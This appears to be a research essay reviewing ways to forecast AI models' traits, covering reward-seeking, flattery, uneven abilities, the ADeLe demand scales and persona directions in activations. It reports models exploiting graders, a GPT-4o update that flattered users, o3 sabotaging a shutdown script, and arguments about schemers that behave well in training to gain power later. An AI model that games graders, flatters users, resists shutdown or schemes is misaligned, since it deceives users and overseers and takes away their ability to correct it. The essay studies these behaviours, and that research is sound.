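The researchers also tried the method on models whose leanings they already knew. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to exploit flaws in its graders. That version's average gap on comprehensions was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A version of another model, Kimi K2.5, had learned this kind of cheating less thoroughly, and its gap changed far less.

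This is the best evidence for Karpathy's essay. The measurements came eight months later, and the trait grew with the pressure that was supposed to produce it. The o3 model is older than the essay, but it can still serve as a test by Scerri and Worrall's standard, because Karpathy couldn't have used measurements that nobody had made. Karpathy surely knew of models that gamed their tests, so the trend is stronger evidence than the mere existence of the trait. The forecast also doesn't distinguish reasoning about the grader from pleasing the grader, as Højmark and colleagues do. A model can work out exactly how it is being graded and then ignore that knowledge, or please the grader without reasoning about the setting.

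*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after its reinforcement learning, and did not replicate the trend. One course project doesn't overturn the o3 result, but a forecaster who knew only the essay would have expected the same trend in both models.

The variety of the training might explain the difference. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, sets out a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that more varied training, with computing power held fixed, favours strategies that work across many kinds of task. Reward-seeking is one of these, because guessing what the grader wants helps on every task, whereas a habit like checking sums helps only on tasks that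 involve arithmetic. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can start out very improbable and still dominate after training if the tasks are varied enough. Nobody has shown that variety explains the difference between o3 and Olmo. An experimenter could test this by training copies of one model on few and on many kinds of task, with equal computing power, and measuring the grader gap in each.

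People who reason from a system's training disagree about what to expect of it. Alex Turner, an AI researcher who writes as turntrout, had argued that reward is not, in general, what a trained system pursues. Rewarding a system for putting rubbish away strengthens its routines for recognising rubbish and picking it up, without necessarily making it want reward. Turner and Karpathy know the same facts about how these systems are made, but they disagree about which of several habits that would earn the reward will be strengthened by training.

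Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that anyone who finds reward-seekers plausible should take several similar motivations just as seriously. The definition that Højmark and colleagues use does not distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to avoid modification. These two models might behave differently once nobody is grading them, which is when a forecast would be most useful.

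### Flattery

The forecast about flattery has less independent support than it appears to have. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, because it flattered users. The company traced the fault partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The case closely fits Karpathy's mechanism, but it can't test the forecast because it happened seven months before the essay, was widely reported, and probably helped to inspire the forecast.

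The o3 measurements offer indirect evidence about flattery. The run trained the model on capabilities, not on pleasing customers, and the model's deference to graders grew while its preference for users over other authorities hardly changed. We would expect this if each training pressure produces its own trait. A proper test would also train copies of a model on users' ratings and check whether their preference for users then grows. The method would probably work for this, since it gave the right answer on short coding tasks for a model that Højmark and colleagues had deliberately trained to flatter users. In the forum discussion of *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*, one of the researchers agreed that the technique could measure flattery, and added that the team had done little to explore such uses.

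### Uneven ability

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents 544 questions that people find easy. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. The study tested 18 models six times on every question.

The five best models were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also estimated how often a model would answer each of a family's four questions correctly on all four tries. The same five models averaged 86 per cent on this measure, and the weakest of the 18 scored 19 per cent.

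Much of the drop, which looks like unevenness, comes from requiring sixteen correct answers in a row. A model that is right 99 per cent of the time, with independent errors, gets sixteen in a row right only 85 per cent of the time. People might do worse. Human testers working without tools got 90.8 per cent of the original questions right, and someone with that success rate and independent errors would get sixteen in a row right about a fifth of the time. Kelly and colleagues gave their testers one attempt at each original question and none of the variants, so the true human figure is unknown.

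The order of difficulty is better evidence. Across 19 categories of question, the rank correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64, where 1 means the same order and −1 means the exact reverse. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right. Models did badly at counting objects and reading text in pictures, which were among the easiest categories for people.

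Part of that reversal may come from how the researchers chose the questions. They kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once. In categories where models are strong, such as logic, the writers would have needed trickier questions to make a model fail, and those are harder for people too. Where models are weak, plain questions would do. This selection alone could make the order of difficulty differ between models and people, and measuring its effect would require a sample of everyday tasks chosen without regard to who fails them. The selection did not depend on the quirks of 16 of the 18 models in the final results, because those models came out after the researchers had finished collecting questions.

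Karpathy's general claim holds up better on this test than the example he gave. Counting letters is a simple text procedure, and most failures on such procedures now come from the smallest models, which produced 111 of the 132 that Kelly and colleagues found. On SimpleBench, a set of trick questions and everyday reasoning problems in text, nine people averaged 83.7 per cent. The benchmark's site used to carry the claim that this was higher than every model's score, including Claude Fable's 81.9 per cent, but the claim has since been crossed out.

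The remaining weakness is mainly in vision, which accounts for 73 per cent of the wrong answers on Humanity's First Exam. Limited training on images might explain this, but the essay does not predict where models will be weak. A forecaster who expected models to catch up everywhere would have been largely right about text and wrong about images. One smaller finding does fit Karpathy's description of a model as an imitator of text. In 8 per cent of wrong answers, the model accepted a false premise or solved the famous version of a puzzle, overlooking a changed detail.

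### Drives to survive

Near the end of the essay, Karpathy adds a second premise, that language models are a "muddled" case of non-animal intelligence because they keep taking in things humans made. Human writing is full of people who fear death and want power, and it includes many stories about machines that refuse to be switched off.

This premise is true, and it makes the fourth forecast very hard to refute. In 2025 the research group Palisade reported that o3 sometimes sabotaged a script that was about to shut it down. If models had always let the script run, the result would have confirmed that they lack an animal's drive to survive. Since they sometimes interfered, a defender of the forecast can say that the models learned to do so from human text. Either result can be made to fit the forecast, and Solé and colleagues' reading of empty regions had the same fault.

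The forecast becomes testable again if we derive a separate prediction from each possible source of the behaviour. If resistance to shutdown comes from text, it should weaken when developers remove stories of defiant machines from the training data. If it comes from training on scored tasks, which a model can't finish once it has been stopped, it should grow during reinforcement learning and appear mainly when a shutdown would interrupt a task. Resistance that persisted without those stories and with no task to interrupt would suggest a drive that Karpathy's list leaves out.

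Researchers can carry out the first of these experiments. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that text about AI in a model's pretraining data affects how well the model later behaves, and that post-training reduces this effect without removing it. So experimenters can vary the cause that the second premise describes. But the essay gives no estimate of how strong that cause is compared with the others, so nobody can derive a forecast about self-preservation from it.

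### What the size of the space shows

Other arguments about unfamiliar minds start from how many minds are possible. In *The Design Space of Minds-in-General* (2008), Yudkowsky considers every mind that a trillion bits or fewer could specify. There are about two to the trillionth power of them. A claim that all of these minds do something, or that none do, has that many chances to be false, so Yudkowsky concludes that people should resist making either kind of claim.

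Yudkowsky's essay doesn't support treating the vastness of the space as a reason to expect strange or hostile AI, as some readers do. It opens by calling the question of what AIs will be like a trick question, because any two AI designs might have less in common than a person and a petunia. When the essay says that a claim about all minds has many chances to be false, each chance is one more case to check, however rarely such a case turns up. Suppose three bits specify a mind, so that there are eight possible minds. The claim that no possible mind is 111 is false, but if the only factory in the world always sets the first bit to 0, nobody will ever meet the exception. Yudkowsky advises asking what a particular mind's makeup causes it to do. This is close to Karpathy's approach, and the size of the space contributes little to it.

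Yudkowsky also says that humans form a natural class, because they share a brain architecture, and that AIs in general do not. Current language models may be a partial exception, because their designs and training are similar. Humanity's First Exam provides some evidence of this. In families of four questions where at least three models failed, the question failed most often accounted for 61 per cent of the failures on average, compared with the 43 per cent expected if each model's failures had fallen on questions at random. In one family, 15 of the 18 models, which came from three rival companies, failed the same question. A shared origin seems to have given the models some of the same weaknesses, although a similar pattern would appear if one question were simply harder than the others in its family.

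### Counting goals

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined an argument that does try to get a forecast from numbers. Carlsmith's 2023 report *Scheming AIs* concerns models that would behave well in training in order to gain power later. The counting argument for expecting such schemers goes roughly as follows:

1. A model that is not a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to score well in training.
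2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal and still score well, because scoring well now will help it later.
3. So, among the possible models that score well, more are schemers.
4. Other things being equal, training will probably produce a schemer.

Carlsmith doubts the last step because training may not pick models in proportion to their number. He argues more loosely that there seem to be many ways for training to produce a schemer, so the possibility deserves serious weight until someone explains why training would avoid them all.

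In their 2024 essay *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope pointed out that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks cannot learn. Suppose a network has to label 20 pictures as cats or dogs and is trained on the correct labels for ten. There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways to label the other ten, and only one is entirely right. If training were equally likely to produce any of them, a network would almost never get all ten right, yet networks often label new pictures very well. Belrose and Pope concluded that we can infer nothing from the number of ways to go wrong until we know how likely training is to produce each one.

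Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, replied that they had counted the wrong things. He said the count should cover the programs a network could come to run, with simpler programs given more weight. "Label furry things with pointed ears as cats" is simpler than an arbitrary list of labels, so by this count networks should label new pictures correctly. Hubinger thought the count could still favour schemers.

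Hubinger's reply defends the counting argument against the example of the pictures by giving extra weight to simplicity. But that weighting is a claim about what training does, and most of the forecast now depends on it. Supporting the forecast would require showing that schemers' goals are simple in the relevant sense, and that real training favors simplicity strongly enough. Carlsmith's looser version is easier to defend because it assumes less. It gives a reason to investigate schemers but no figure for how likely they are.

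### Why a volume is not yet a probability

The trouble with counting comes from an old puzzle about probability, which the philosopher Bas van Fraassen illustrated with a factory that makes cubes with sides between 0 and 2 centimetres long. If every length is equally likely, the chance that the next cube has a side shorter than 1 centimetre is one half. But the volumes of these cubes range from 0 to 8 cubic centimetres, and a cube with a side shorter than 1 centimetre has a volume below 1 cubic centimetre, so the chance is one eighth if every volume is equally likely.

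Both answers treat all the possibilities alike, and they can't both be right. Spreading probability evenly over the side *s* means spreading it unevenly over the volume *v* = *s*³, with a density of

*p*(*v*) = 1 / (6*v*^(2/3))

which piles up near zero. Mathematicians call a rule for assigning sizes to sets of possibilities a measure, and a measure that gives the whole space a size of 1 can serve as a probability. The cubes do not come with one. Someone who wants to know the chance has to find out how the factory works, or else measure a few hundred cubes.

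A map of possible minds does not show how likely each kind of mind is. The share of the space that a region fills depends on whether the mapmaker counts goals, programs, or settings of a network's internal numbers. Stretching one part of an axis more than the rest can also change which region is largest. Training produces AI systems, so evidence about training could help show which kinds are likely.

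### Getting the measure from training

Developers often add a penalty to reinforcement learning for straying too far from the starting model. In that case the ideal end result has a known form:

new probability of a behaviour ∝ starting probability × e^(reward/*β*)

Here *β* sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose an honest strategy starts out a thousand times as probable as a scheming one, and the scheming one earns 7*β* more reward. Since e⁷ is about 1,100, the two end up about equally probable. If they earn the same reward, the honest strategy remains a thousand times as probable. The number of conceivable kinds of scheming affects the outcome only through the starting probability. Real training stops short of this ideal, partly because what a model learns can depend on which strategies it tries early on. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* illustrates this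 effect, in which strategies that succeed early are then tried more often.

Researchers can measure both the starting point and the rewards. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) does so with the Price equation, which biologists use to track the average level of a trait in a population. In its simplest form, the change in the average equals the covariance between the trait and reproductive success, divided by average success. Suppose a model writes ten answers, and four of them include a double-check of a sum. Three of those four are correct, as are three of the other six. If only correct answers "reproduce", half of the next batch will include a double-check, up from 40 per cent. Double-checking becomes more common because it tended to go with correct answers, even though it was not itself rewarded.

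The experiment followed 15 features inside a language model, each a recurring pattern in its activations, over 20 steps of training on school mathematics problems. Training changed only the later layers, so the same text always received the same feature score, and a feature's average score could move only if the model wrote different texts. A feature's initial correlation with reward was associated with the direction in which its average score moved, but not reliably with how far. The equation is an accounting identity that holds for any population, so matching past changes with it shows little. Predicting the direction from the initial correlation is a forecast, but only over 20 steps and for features much simpler than a goal.

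A more direct approach is to train many systems and count how they turn out. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, trained one small model 60 times on the same 2,400 prompts in the same order, and let it score its own answers from 0 to 9. All 60 runs ended somewhat differently. Some models claimed human feelings, one kind professed love for the universe, and another produced strings of hyphenated nonsense. Zhong presents this as a toy project, and few developers would let a model set its own rewards. But a set of runs like this gives frequencies, which counting arguments lack. If 12 of the 60 runs had produced a model with some trait, the estimate for that training recipe would be 20 per cent, with a standard error of about 5 percentage points.

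Sixty runs are too few to give a good estimate of how often rare outcomes occur. A trait that appeared in none of them could still occur in up to about 5 per cent of runs. A company also can't afford to train its largest model 60 times, so the frequencies have to come from small models, and a trait such as scheming may need abilities that small models don't have.

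## The view that maps can be measurements

Karpathy's essay leads us to expect language models to have uneven abilities, but it doesn't tell us where the weak spots will be. To forecast them, we need to know how much of each ability a task requires and how much the model has, in the same units. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues set out to measure both in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025). They rate questions on 18 kinds of demand, estimate how much of each demand a model can handle, and forecast whether it will answer a new question correctly. Nature published a revised version in 2026.

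### Rating what a question demands

Eleven of the demands are mental abilities, such as logical reasoning and modelling other people's minds, drawn largely from human psychology. Five are kinds of knowledge, such as natural science. The other two, volume and atypicality, make a question harder without calling for a different ability. Volume reflects how long a competent person would need to answer, and atypicality reflects how unlikely the question is to have appeared online or in textbooks. For example, a question with ten simple additions, marked right only if all ten are right, has a higher volume than a question with one, but needs no more skill with numbers. A nineteenth figure, unguessability, is the chance that a random guess is wrong, which is 75 per cent for a multiple-choice question with four options.

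Each demand has a rubric, a written guide that describes the levels from 0 (none) to 5 (very high, or beyond) and gives three example questions for each level. Zhou and colleagues wanted each level to mean the same thing on every scale. Their rule of thumb is that about one person in 10 can solve a question at level 2, one in 100 at level 3 and one in 1,000 at level 4. On the knowledge scales, the levels run roughly from elementary school to graduate study.

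GPT-4o rated each question against one rubric at a time, reasoning step by step before giving a score. For example, a question might describe Sally leaving a marble in a basket and Anne moving it while Sally is away, then ask where Sally will look. That question might score 4 for modelling minds and 0 for reasoning about quantities. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 existing benchmarks, producing 289,944 ratings. Zhou and colleagues call the rated collection ADeLe.

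### From answers to an ability

Fifteen language models then answered the questions. To place a model on the natural science scale, Zhou and colleagues keep only the questions on which no other demand scores higher than natural science, which leaves 3,785. They calculate the share the model answers correctly at each level and fit an S-shaped curve to those shares. The model's ability is the level at which the curve falls to 50 per cent. For Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, it is 4.3.

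The curve has the form

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(*k*(*d* − *a*)))

where *d* is the demand, *a* is the ability and *k* is the steepness. If *k* is 1, a model with an ability of 4.3 succeeds as follows:

| Demand level | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 2 | 91% |
| 3 | 79% |
| 4 | 57% |
| 4.3 | 50% |
| 5 | 33% |

The model fails about one question in five at level 3, so an ability of 4.3 doesn't mean that it solves everything up to level 4.3.

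Llama-3.1-405B got 62 per cent of the 3,785 questions right. Adding 500 copies of each of the 699 questions at level 5 would lower that figure to below 40 per cent, but the share correct at each level would not change, and its ability would still be 4.3. Burden, one of the co-authors, uses the mazes to draw this distinction between performance and capability.

Two details of the fitting affect the scores of very weak and very strong models. In practice Zhou and colleagues compute ability as the area under the curve from level 0 upwards. For the curve in the table this gives 4.31, so the choice of definition hardly matters. But a shallow curve with *k* = 0.3 that passes 50 per cent at level 1 has an area of about 2.8, so a weak model can look much more able by area than by the 50 per cent level. The researchers also add an imaginary result of no successes at level 20 and give it half the total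 weight in the fit. Some of the best models succeed on more than half of the questions at level 5. Their estimated abilities are above 5, and those figures depend on how the curve runs from the last real questions to the imaginary point.

### Scales that stay put when new models arrive

Psychologists usually estimate a person's ability partly from how other people did on the same test. This works because human populations change slowly, but the population of AI models changes every few months. Suppose a scale sets the average model at 100, and one model scores 110. After a dozen stronger models come out, the same model might score 90 without having changed. Zhou and colleagues point out that the number of factors found in factor analyses of language models fell from three to one within months, probably because the later study used different models.

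Their own method estimates a model's abilities from that model's answers alone. A psychologist with 50 answers from one person also needs data from other people, but 16,108 answers from one model are enough on their own. Adding a sixteenth model therefore can't change the estimates for the first fifteen, and a result from this year should be comparable with one from five years' time. This is a strong reason for anyone tracking AI systems on a map to fix the axes in advance.

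The abilities depend more on AI models than this suggests. Zhou and colleagues included only benchmarks on which models at about the level of GPT-4 scored below 75 per cent. The level 3 questions therefore come from benchmarks that were difficult for the models of 2024, and level 3 questions from elsewhere might give a higher ability. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the curves also depend on which demands happen to occur together in the collected questions, because they kept only the questions where one demand dominates.

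The scales are also tied to people by the rule of thumb about how many can solve a question. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) replaces this rule with an estimate, for each question, of the share *p* of the world's population that would solve it. The estimate is based on real test results, which a language model adjusts for who sat the test. The question's level is −log(*p*). With logarithms to base 10, a question that one person in 100 can solve is at level 2, but the original rule puts it at level 3.

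This one-level shift would not matter if we used only the differences between levels. But Zhou and colleagues say they designed the levels as a ratio scale, like length, on which a question at level 6 demands twice as much as one at level 3. They interpret this to mean that doubling the demand halves the log-odds of success (the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). In the example above, the log-odds are 4.3 − *d*, so doubling the demand from level 2 to level 4 cuts them from 2.3 to 0.3, which is far more than half. If the log-odds did halve with each doubling, they would stay above zero, so success would never fall to 50 per cent and no model would have an ability. The scales might support saying that one model is a level above another, but not that it is twice as able.

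### Forecasting success question by question

To test prediction, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate forecaster for each of the 15 models. Each forecaster is a random forest, which averages the answers of many decision trees. It takes the 19 figures for a question and estimates the probability that the model will answer correctly. They compared this method with a random forest that receives a numerical summary of the question's words, and with a small Llama model that they trained further to predict the result from the question's text.

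They scored the forecasters on AUROC, the chance that a forecaster ranks a random success above a random failure. Suppose a forecaster gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 to three questions that the model gets right, and 0.6 and 0.2 to two that it gets wrong. The success has the higher probability in five of the six possible pairs of a success and a failure, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

A forecaster can rank questions well and still give the wrong probabilities. It is well calibrated if, for example, the model gets about 70 per cent of the questions right when the forecast is 70 per cent. Calibration error is the average gap between the forecast and the share of questions the model gets right, across groups of questions with similar forecasts. A forecaster that gives every question the model's overall accuracy can have almost no calibration error, but its AUROC is 0.5 because it doesn't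 rank the questions.

The table gives AUROC, with calibration error in percentage points in brackets. The averages give more weight to the more accurate models.

| Questions to forecast | Demand ratings | Word summaries | Retrained Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.838 (1.1) | 0.805 (3.2) | 0.840 (4.3) |
| Tasks left out of training | 0.811 (2.4) | 0.740 (4.7) | 0.788 (7.5) |
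| Benchmarks left out of training | 0.747 (3.8) | 0.480 (11.4) | 0.692 (12.1) |

The AUROC figures for the demand ratings are those of the Nature version, which differ from the preprint's by no more than 0.001. (Two table captions in its supplement seem to have swapped "task" and "benchmark"; the labels here follow the preprint.)

On familiar tasks, the demand ratings only match the retrained Llama in AUROC, though they are better calibrated. They outperform it on unfamiliar material, where the wording of questions is a poorer guide. On benchmarks left out of training, the word summaries do slightly worse than guessing. These benchmarks are the fairest test, because questions from the same task resemble one another and a forecaster can do well by recognising the task.

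The average for unseen benchmarks combines very different results for different kinds of model. For GPT-4o, the demand ratings reach 0.826 and the retrained Llama 0.740. For o1, which OpenAI trained to work through a problem at length before answering, they reach 0.710 and 0.704. Across the six reasoning models like o1, the demand ratings lead by 0.006 to 0.044. Zhou and colleagues attribute much of the drop to gaps in the collection, especially a shortage of very hard questions that strong models fail. This is plausible, and adding such questions would test it.

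Publicity for the method makes it sound more accurate than the preprint does. Microsoft's *ADeLe* says the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88 per cent accuracy for models like GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. The preprint's AUROC for GPT-4o is 0.882, so the claim appears to treat AUROC as a percentage of correct forecasts. The two measures can differ widely. Since o1 answered 84 per cent of the questions correctly, always forecasting success for it would be right 84 per cent of the time but have an AUROC of 0.5. The 0.882 also comes from familiar tasks, and GPT-4o's AUROC on unseen tasks was 0.852.

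### Whether a model's position makes the forecast

The random forest learns from thousands of a model's past answers which combinations of demands are associated with failure, and it must be retrained for each model. It never uses the ability profile, the list of the model's 18 abilities. Its success is good evidence that the ratings contain useful information about questions, but much weaker evidence that a model's position on the map predicts what the model will do.

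In the supplement, Zhou and colleagues test a formula that does use the position. It subtracts each demand from the matching ability and converts the difference into a probability:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − demand))

It then takes a kind of average of the 18 probabilities and a figure for how guessable the question is. The best version had an AUROC of 0.757 and a calibration error of 10.6 points, compared with 0.838 and about 1 point for the random forest on familiar tasks. Zhou and colleagues report no held-out split for the formula. They used the same collection of questions to estimate the abilities and to compare three kinds of average, so the formula might do worse on new benchmarks.

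An example from the preprint shows a difficulty with the formula. A model has four abilities, at levels 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question demands levels 0, 4, 1 and 0. Zhou and colleagues say we can predict that the model will fail, and explain the failure by its second ability, which is two levels too low. The formula turns the four gaps into probabilities of 0.73, 0.12, 0.95 and 0.88. Their geometric mean (the fourth root of their product) is 0.52, so the formula gives the model about an even chance of success. The version of the formula with the best AUROC gives 0.57.

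The explanation assumes that the weakest of the four abilities decides the result. But the formula lets strength in one ability partly make up for weakness in another, and the version that allowed more compensation ranked questions better than the geometric mean did. If abilities do compensate for one another, finding one that falls short isn't enough to explain a failure.

### How many axes the forecasts need

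Atypicality, volume and unguessability describe how someone wrote a question more than what kind of thinking it requires. If they did most of the predicting, the map would owe little of its success to its axes for abilities. Zhou and colleagues therefore retrained the random forest without them, and also tried other sets of inputs:

| Inputs to the forecaster | Familiar tasks | Unseen tasks | Unseen benchmarks |
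|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 figures | 0.838 | 0.811 | 0.747 |
| Without atypicality, volume and unguessability | 0.827 | 0.798 | 0.731 |
| Only atypicality, volume and unguessability | 0.742 | 0.701 | 0.644 |
| The six most useful figures | 0.811 | 0.784 | 0.742 |
| One rating of overall difficulty | 0.729 | 0.704 | 0.699 |

Without those three figures, the forecaster keeps about 94 per cent of its advantage over guessing on unseen benchmarks. The three figures still predict a good deal when used alone, perhaps partly because two of them, atypicality and volume, tend to rise with the other demands.

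The last row is more troubling for a map with many axes. To get the single rating, Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rate each question's difficulty from 1 to 5. The full set of 19 figures beats this rating by 0.109 on familiar tasks, but by only 0.048 on unseen benchmarks. For two of the reasoning models, the larger versions of Qwen that DeepSeek had trained on its R1 model's answers, the single rating did slightly better than the full set. Six figures also do almost as well as 19 on unseen benchmarks. Shmueli's breakdown of forecasting error would lead us to expect this, since each extra axis adds something to estimate from limited data.

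The detailed ratings beat both Bloom's taxonomy, which teachers use to sort learning goals, and an existing classification of requests to AI systems by type. Even with the overall difficulty rating added, neither scored above 0.711 on unseen benchmarks. So the choice of axes matters, but much of what the map predicts is how hard a question is in general.

### A language model as rater

Five of the co-authors checked GPT-4o's ratings on 900 questions, 50 for each demand. Three of them rated each question separately, and the group then settled disagreements. GPT-4o's average agreement with the settled ratings was 0.86, on an index where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the result expected from random scoring. This is less exact than it sounds, because two raters who always differed by one level would score about 0.83 on the usual formula, and one level is a large difference on a six-level scale.

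Some disagreements were larger. For a multiple-choice question about the results of fertilisation, the people gave a 0 for knowledge of applied science and GPT-4o gave a 4. The people may have classed the question as natural science and GPT-4o as medicine.

GPT-4o was the easiest model to forecast, both when it was the rater and when Zhou and colleagues repeated the work with DeepSeek-V3 as the rater. Its AUROC with DeepSeek-V3's ratings was 0.876, which is evidence against the concern that GPT-4o was easy to forecast only because it rated as difficult whatever it could not do itself. The averages for all 15 models also hardly changed. A much smaller Llama model was a worse rater, but its ratings still gave an AUROC of 0.714 on unseen benchmarks.

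These checks resolve the suspicion about GPT-4o, but not a broader one about using language models as raters. Two models trained on much the same text could both have learned which tasks are hard for models, and their ratings would then predict well even if the scales were mislabelled. The most useful single rating was for "calibrating knowns and unknowns", the ability to tell what one knows from what one doesn't, but it could be mainly another measure of general difficulty. Agreement between people and GPT-4o shows that they interpret the rubrics in similar ways. To show that a scale measures the ability it is named after, we would need the kind of evidence that Cronbach and Meehl describe, such as training that improves one ability and raises a model's score on that scale but not on the others.

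### Demands that rise together

Zhou and colleagues describe their explanations as causal, and say that their method lets us ask what would happen if a demand were lower. The causal claim is hard to support when the demands rise and fall together. Ratings for forming concepts and abstractions correlate strongly with those for logic and for monitoring one's own thinking, in two cases above 0.8. When a model fails a question that scores high on all of these, we can't tell which ability it lacked. Zhou and colleagues argue that the demands are still distinct because a question could in principle be high on one and low on another. An experimenter could write pairs of questions that differ in only one demand and see whether success changes as the curves predict.

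Some parts of the map have very few questions. The curves for modelling other minds are based on only about 300, so the finding that reasoning models do better on that scale is tentative. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0* lists just 34 questions in the one task labelled as spatial. When Zhou and colleagues looked only at questions where spatial reasoning was the dominant demand, success didn't fall as the rating rose, though it did on the other 17 scales. In this collection, the spatial scale therefore fails the simplest test of a measure of difficulty. All the questions are text, which leaves out vision, where Kelly and colleagues found most of the remaining failures on questions that people find easy.

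### Explaining results that seem to conflict

The ratings are probably most useful when they describe tests instead of models. Researchers have argued for years about whether language models can reason, often by citing different benchmarks. A version of Qwen with 14 billion parameters, trained on answers from DeepSeek's R1, scored 61.8 per cent on the easy half of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad-style mathematics problems, and 13.3 per cent on the hard half. These two scores could be cited on opposite sides of the argument. Most of the easy problems are rated around level 3 for reasoning, while more of the hard ones are rated level 4, which is close to the limit of that model's ability. It is therefore more useful to ask how much reasoning a model can manage than whether it can reason at all.

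The ratings explain the direction of the change, but a single scale doesn't predict its size without more information. With the steepness of 1 used in the formula, making every problem one level harder would lower the model's score from 61.8 per cent to about 37, not the observed 13. A steeper curve could account for the difference, and so could the other demands, several of which also rise in the hard half.

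The ratings of the questions also show when a benchmark measures something other than what its name suggests. A set of civil service exam questions that supposedly tests logic also requires considerable ability on most of the other scales. Several tests of reasoning about time cover such a narrow range of difficulty that they could hardly detect an improvement. Most questions in MATH500, which companies often cite as evidence of reasoning, are at levels 2 and 3. These findings use only the ratings, so they don't depend on whether the ability profiles are right.

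### Use on newer models

The strongest of the original 15 models, o1 from December 2024, already reached the top of the scales. Zhou and colleagues plan to add a second rubric to divide questions now at level 5 into levels 5 to 10. Until there are enough questions at those levels, the ability scores of stronger models will depend heavily on the imaginary point at level 20.

Running a large benchmark is expensive, so *Scales++* (Bean, Seedat and colleagues, 2025), by researchers outside the original team, uses the ratings on 16 of the scales to choose a small sample of questions that makes a wide range of demands. It then estimates a model's score on the whole benchmark from the model's answers to the sample. The researchers tested this with six newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many fields. The table gives the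 average error in the estimated score, in percentage points.

| Share of questions used | Random sample | Sample chosen with the scales |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 6.6 | 5.6 |
| 1% | 5.3 | 3.5 |
| 2% | 3.2 | 2.9 |

The gain is substantial at 1 per cent but within the margin of error at 2 per cent. On an older collection of six benchmarks, the scales helped with the smallest samples, but at 2 per cent a random sample did equally well. Encouragingly, GPT-4o's ratings were useful for questions that GPT-4o mostly can't answer itself. But the method estimates a total score, for which errors on individual questions can cancel out, and it fits new curves to each model's answers on each benchmark. It therefore doesn't test whether an ability profile from one set of questions carries over to another.

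*Cognitive Demand Steering for Adaptive Meta-Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) scores each task from 0 to 5 on 16 similar dimensions and uses the scores to steer the model's reasoning. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) extends the rating approach from what models can do to what they tend to do. One of its co-authors thinks this extension could be useful for AI safety, as he writes in *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*.

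## The view that the axes lie inside the model

Zhou and colleagues wrote their 18 scales first and then placed models on them. Researchers can instead look for axes in a model's activations, the numbers inside it. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Assistant Axis* for personas, the characters a language model can present in a conversation. After post-training, a model speaks as a helpful assistant by default, but it can still play a pirate or a physicist. Lu and colleagues mapped hundreds of these characters and looked for the assistant among them. Their map covers dispositions, which are what a model tends to do, rather than what it can do.

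### From role-play to a map

Lu and colleagues studied Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, which anyone can download and inspect. They used another model to help list 275 roles, including gamer, consultant, oracle, whale and hive. Each role came with five instructions for playing it, and each of the three models answered the same 240 questions under each instruction, giving 1,200 answers per role. One question was what the model thinks of people who take credit for others' work. A diplomatic character should answer it differently from an acerbic one.

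Another model then judged whether each answer played the role fully, played it while admitting to being an AI, or did not play it at all. Lu and colleagues discarded the last group and averaged the activations at a layer halfway through the model over all the words in the remaining answers. They averaged full and partial performances of each role separately. Each average is a long list of numbers that serves as one point, and each model had between 377 and 463 points.

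They then computed the principal components, the directions along which the points vary most. Covering 70 per cent of the variance took 4 components for Gemma, 8 for Qwen and 19 for Llama. Those numbers are small for about 400 points, but averaging over hundreds of answers had already removed most of the differences between individual answers. On 18,777 answers from ordinary chats, the persona components accounted for only 19 to 34 per cent of the variation in activations. The rest probably reflects the answers' topics and phrasing.

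Lu and colleagues located the assistant by asking the same questions without assigning a role. On the first component, the assistant was 3 per cent of the way in from the most extreme role. On the next nine, it was between 27 and 50 per cent of the way in. Roles such as reviewer and consultant are close to the assistant on the first component, and bards, ghosts and tricksters are at the far end.

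The first component therefore seemed to measure likeness to the assistant. For their experiments, Lu and colleagues defined that direction more directly and called it the Assistant Axis:

Assistant Axis = average activations of the default assistant − average activations of the fully played roles

They compared it with the first component by cosine, which is 1 for directions that coincide and 0 for directions at right angles. At the middle layer the cosine was above 0.71 in all three models, an angle of less than 45 degrees. They recommend the subtraction for replications because the first component of another model may be unrelated to the assistant.

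### Directions that start with a name

The subtraction follows earlier work on persona vectors by Chen and colleagues (2025). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the method. A researcher describes a trait, such as flattery, and the model answers questions under instructions to show the trait and again under instructions to avoid it. The persona vector is the difference between the model's average activations in the two cases. Developers can track how far the activations move along the vector during a conversation, subtract a multiple of it to suppress the trait, or use it to detect that further training has changed the model's character.

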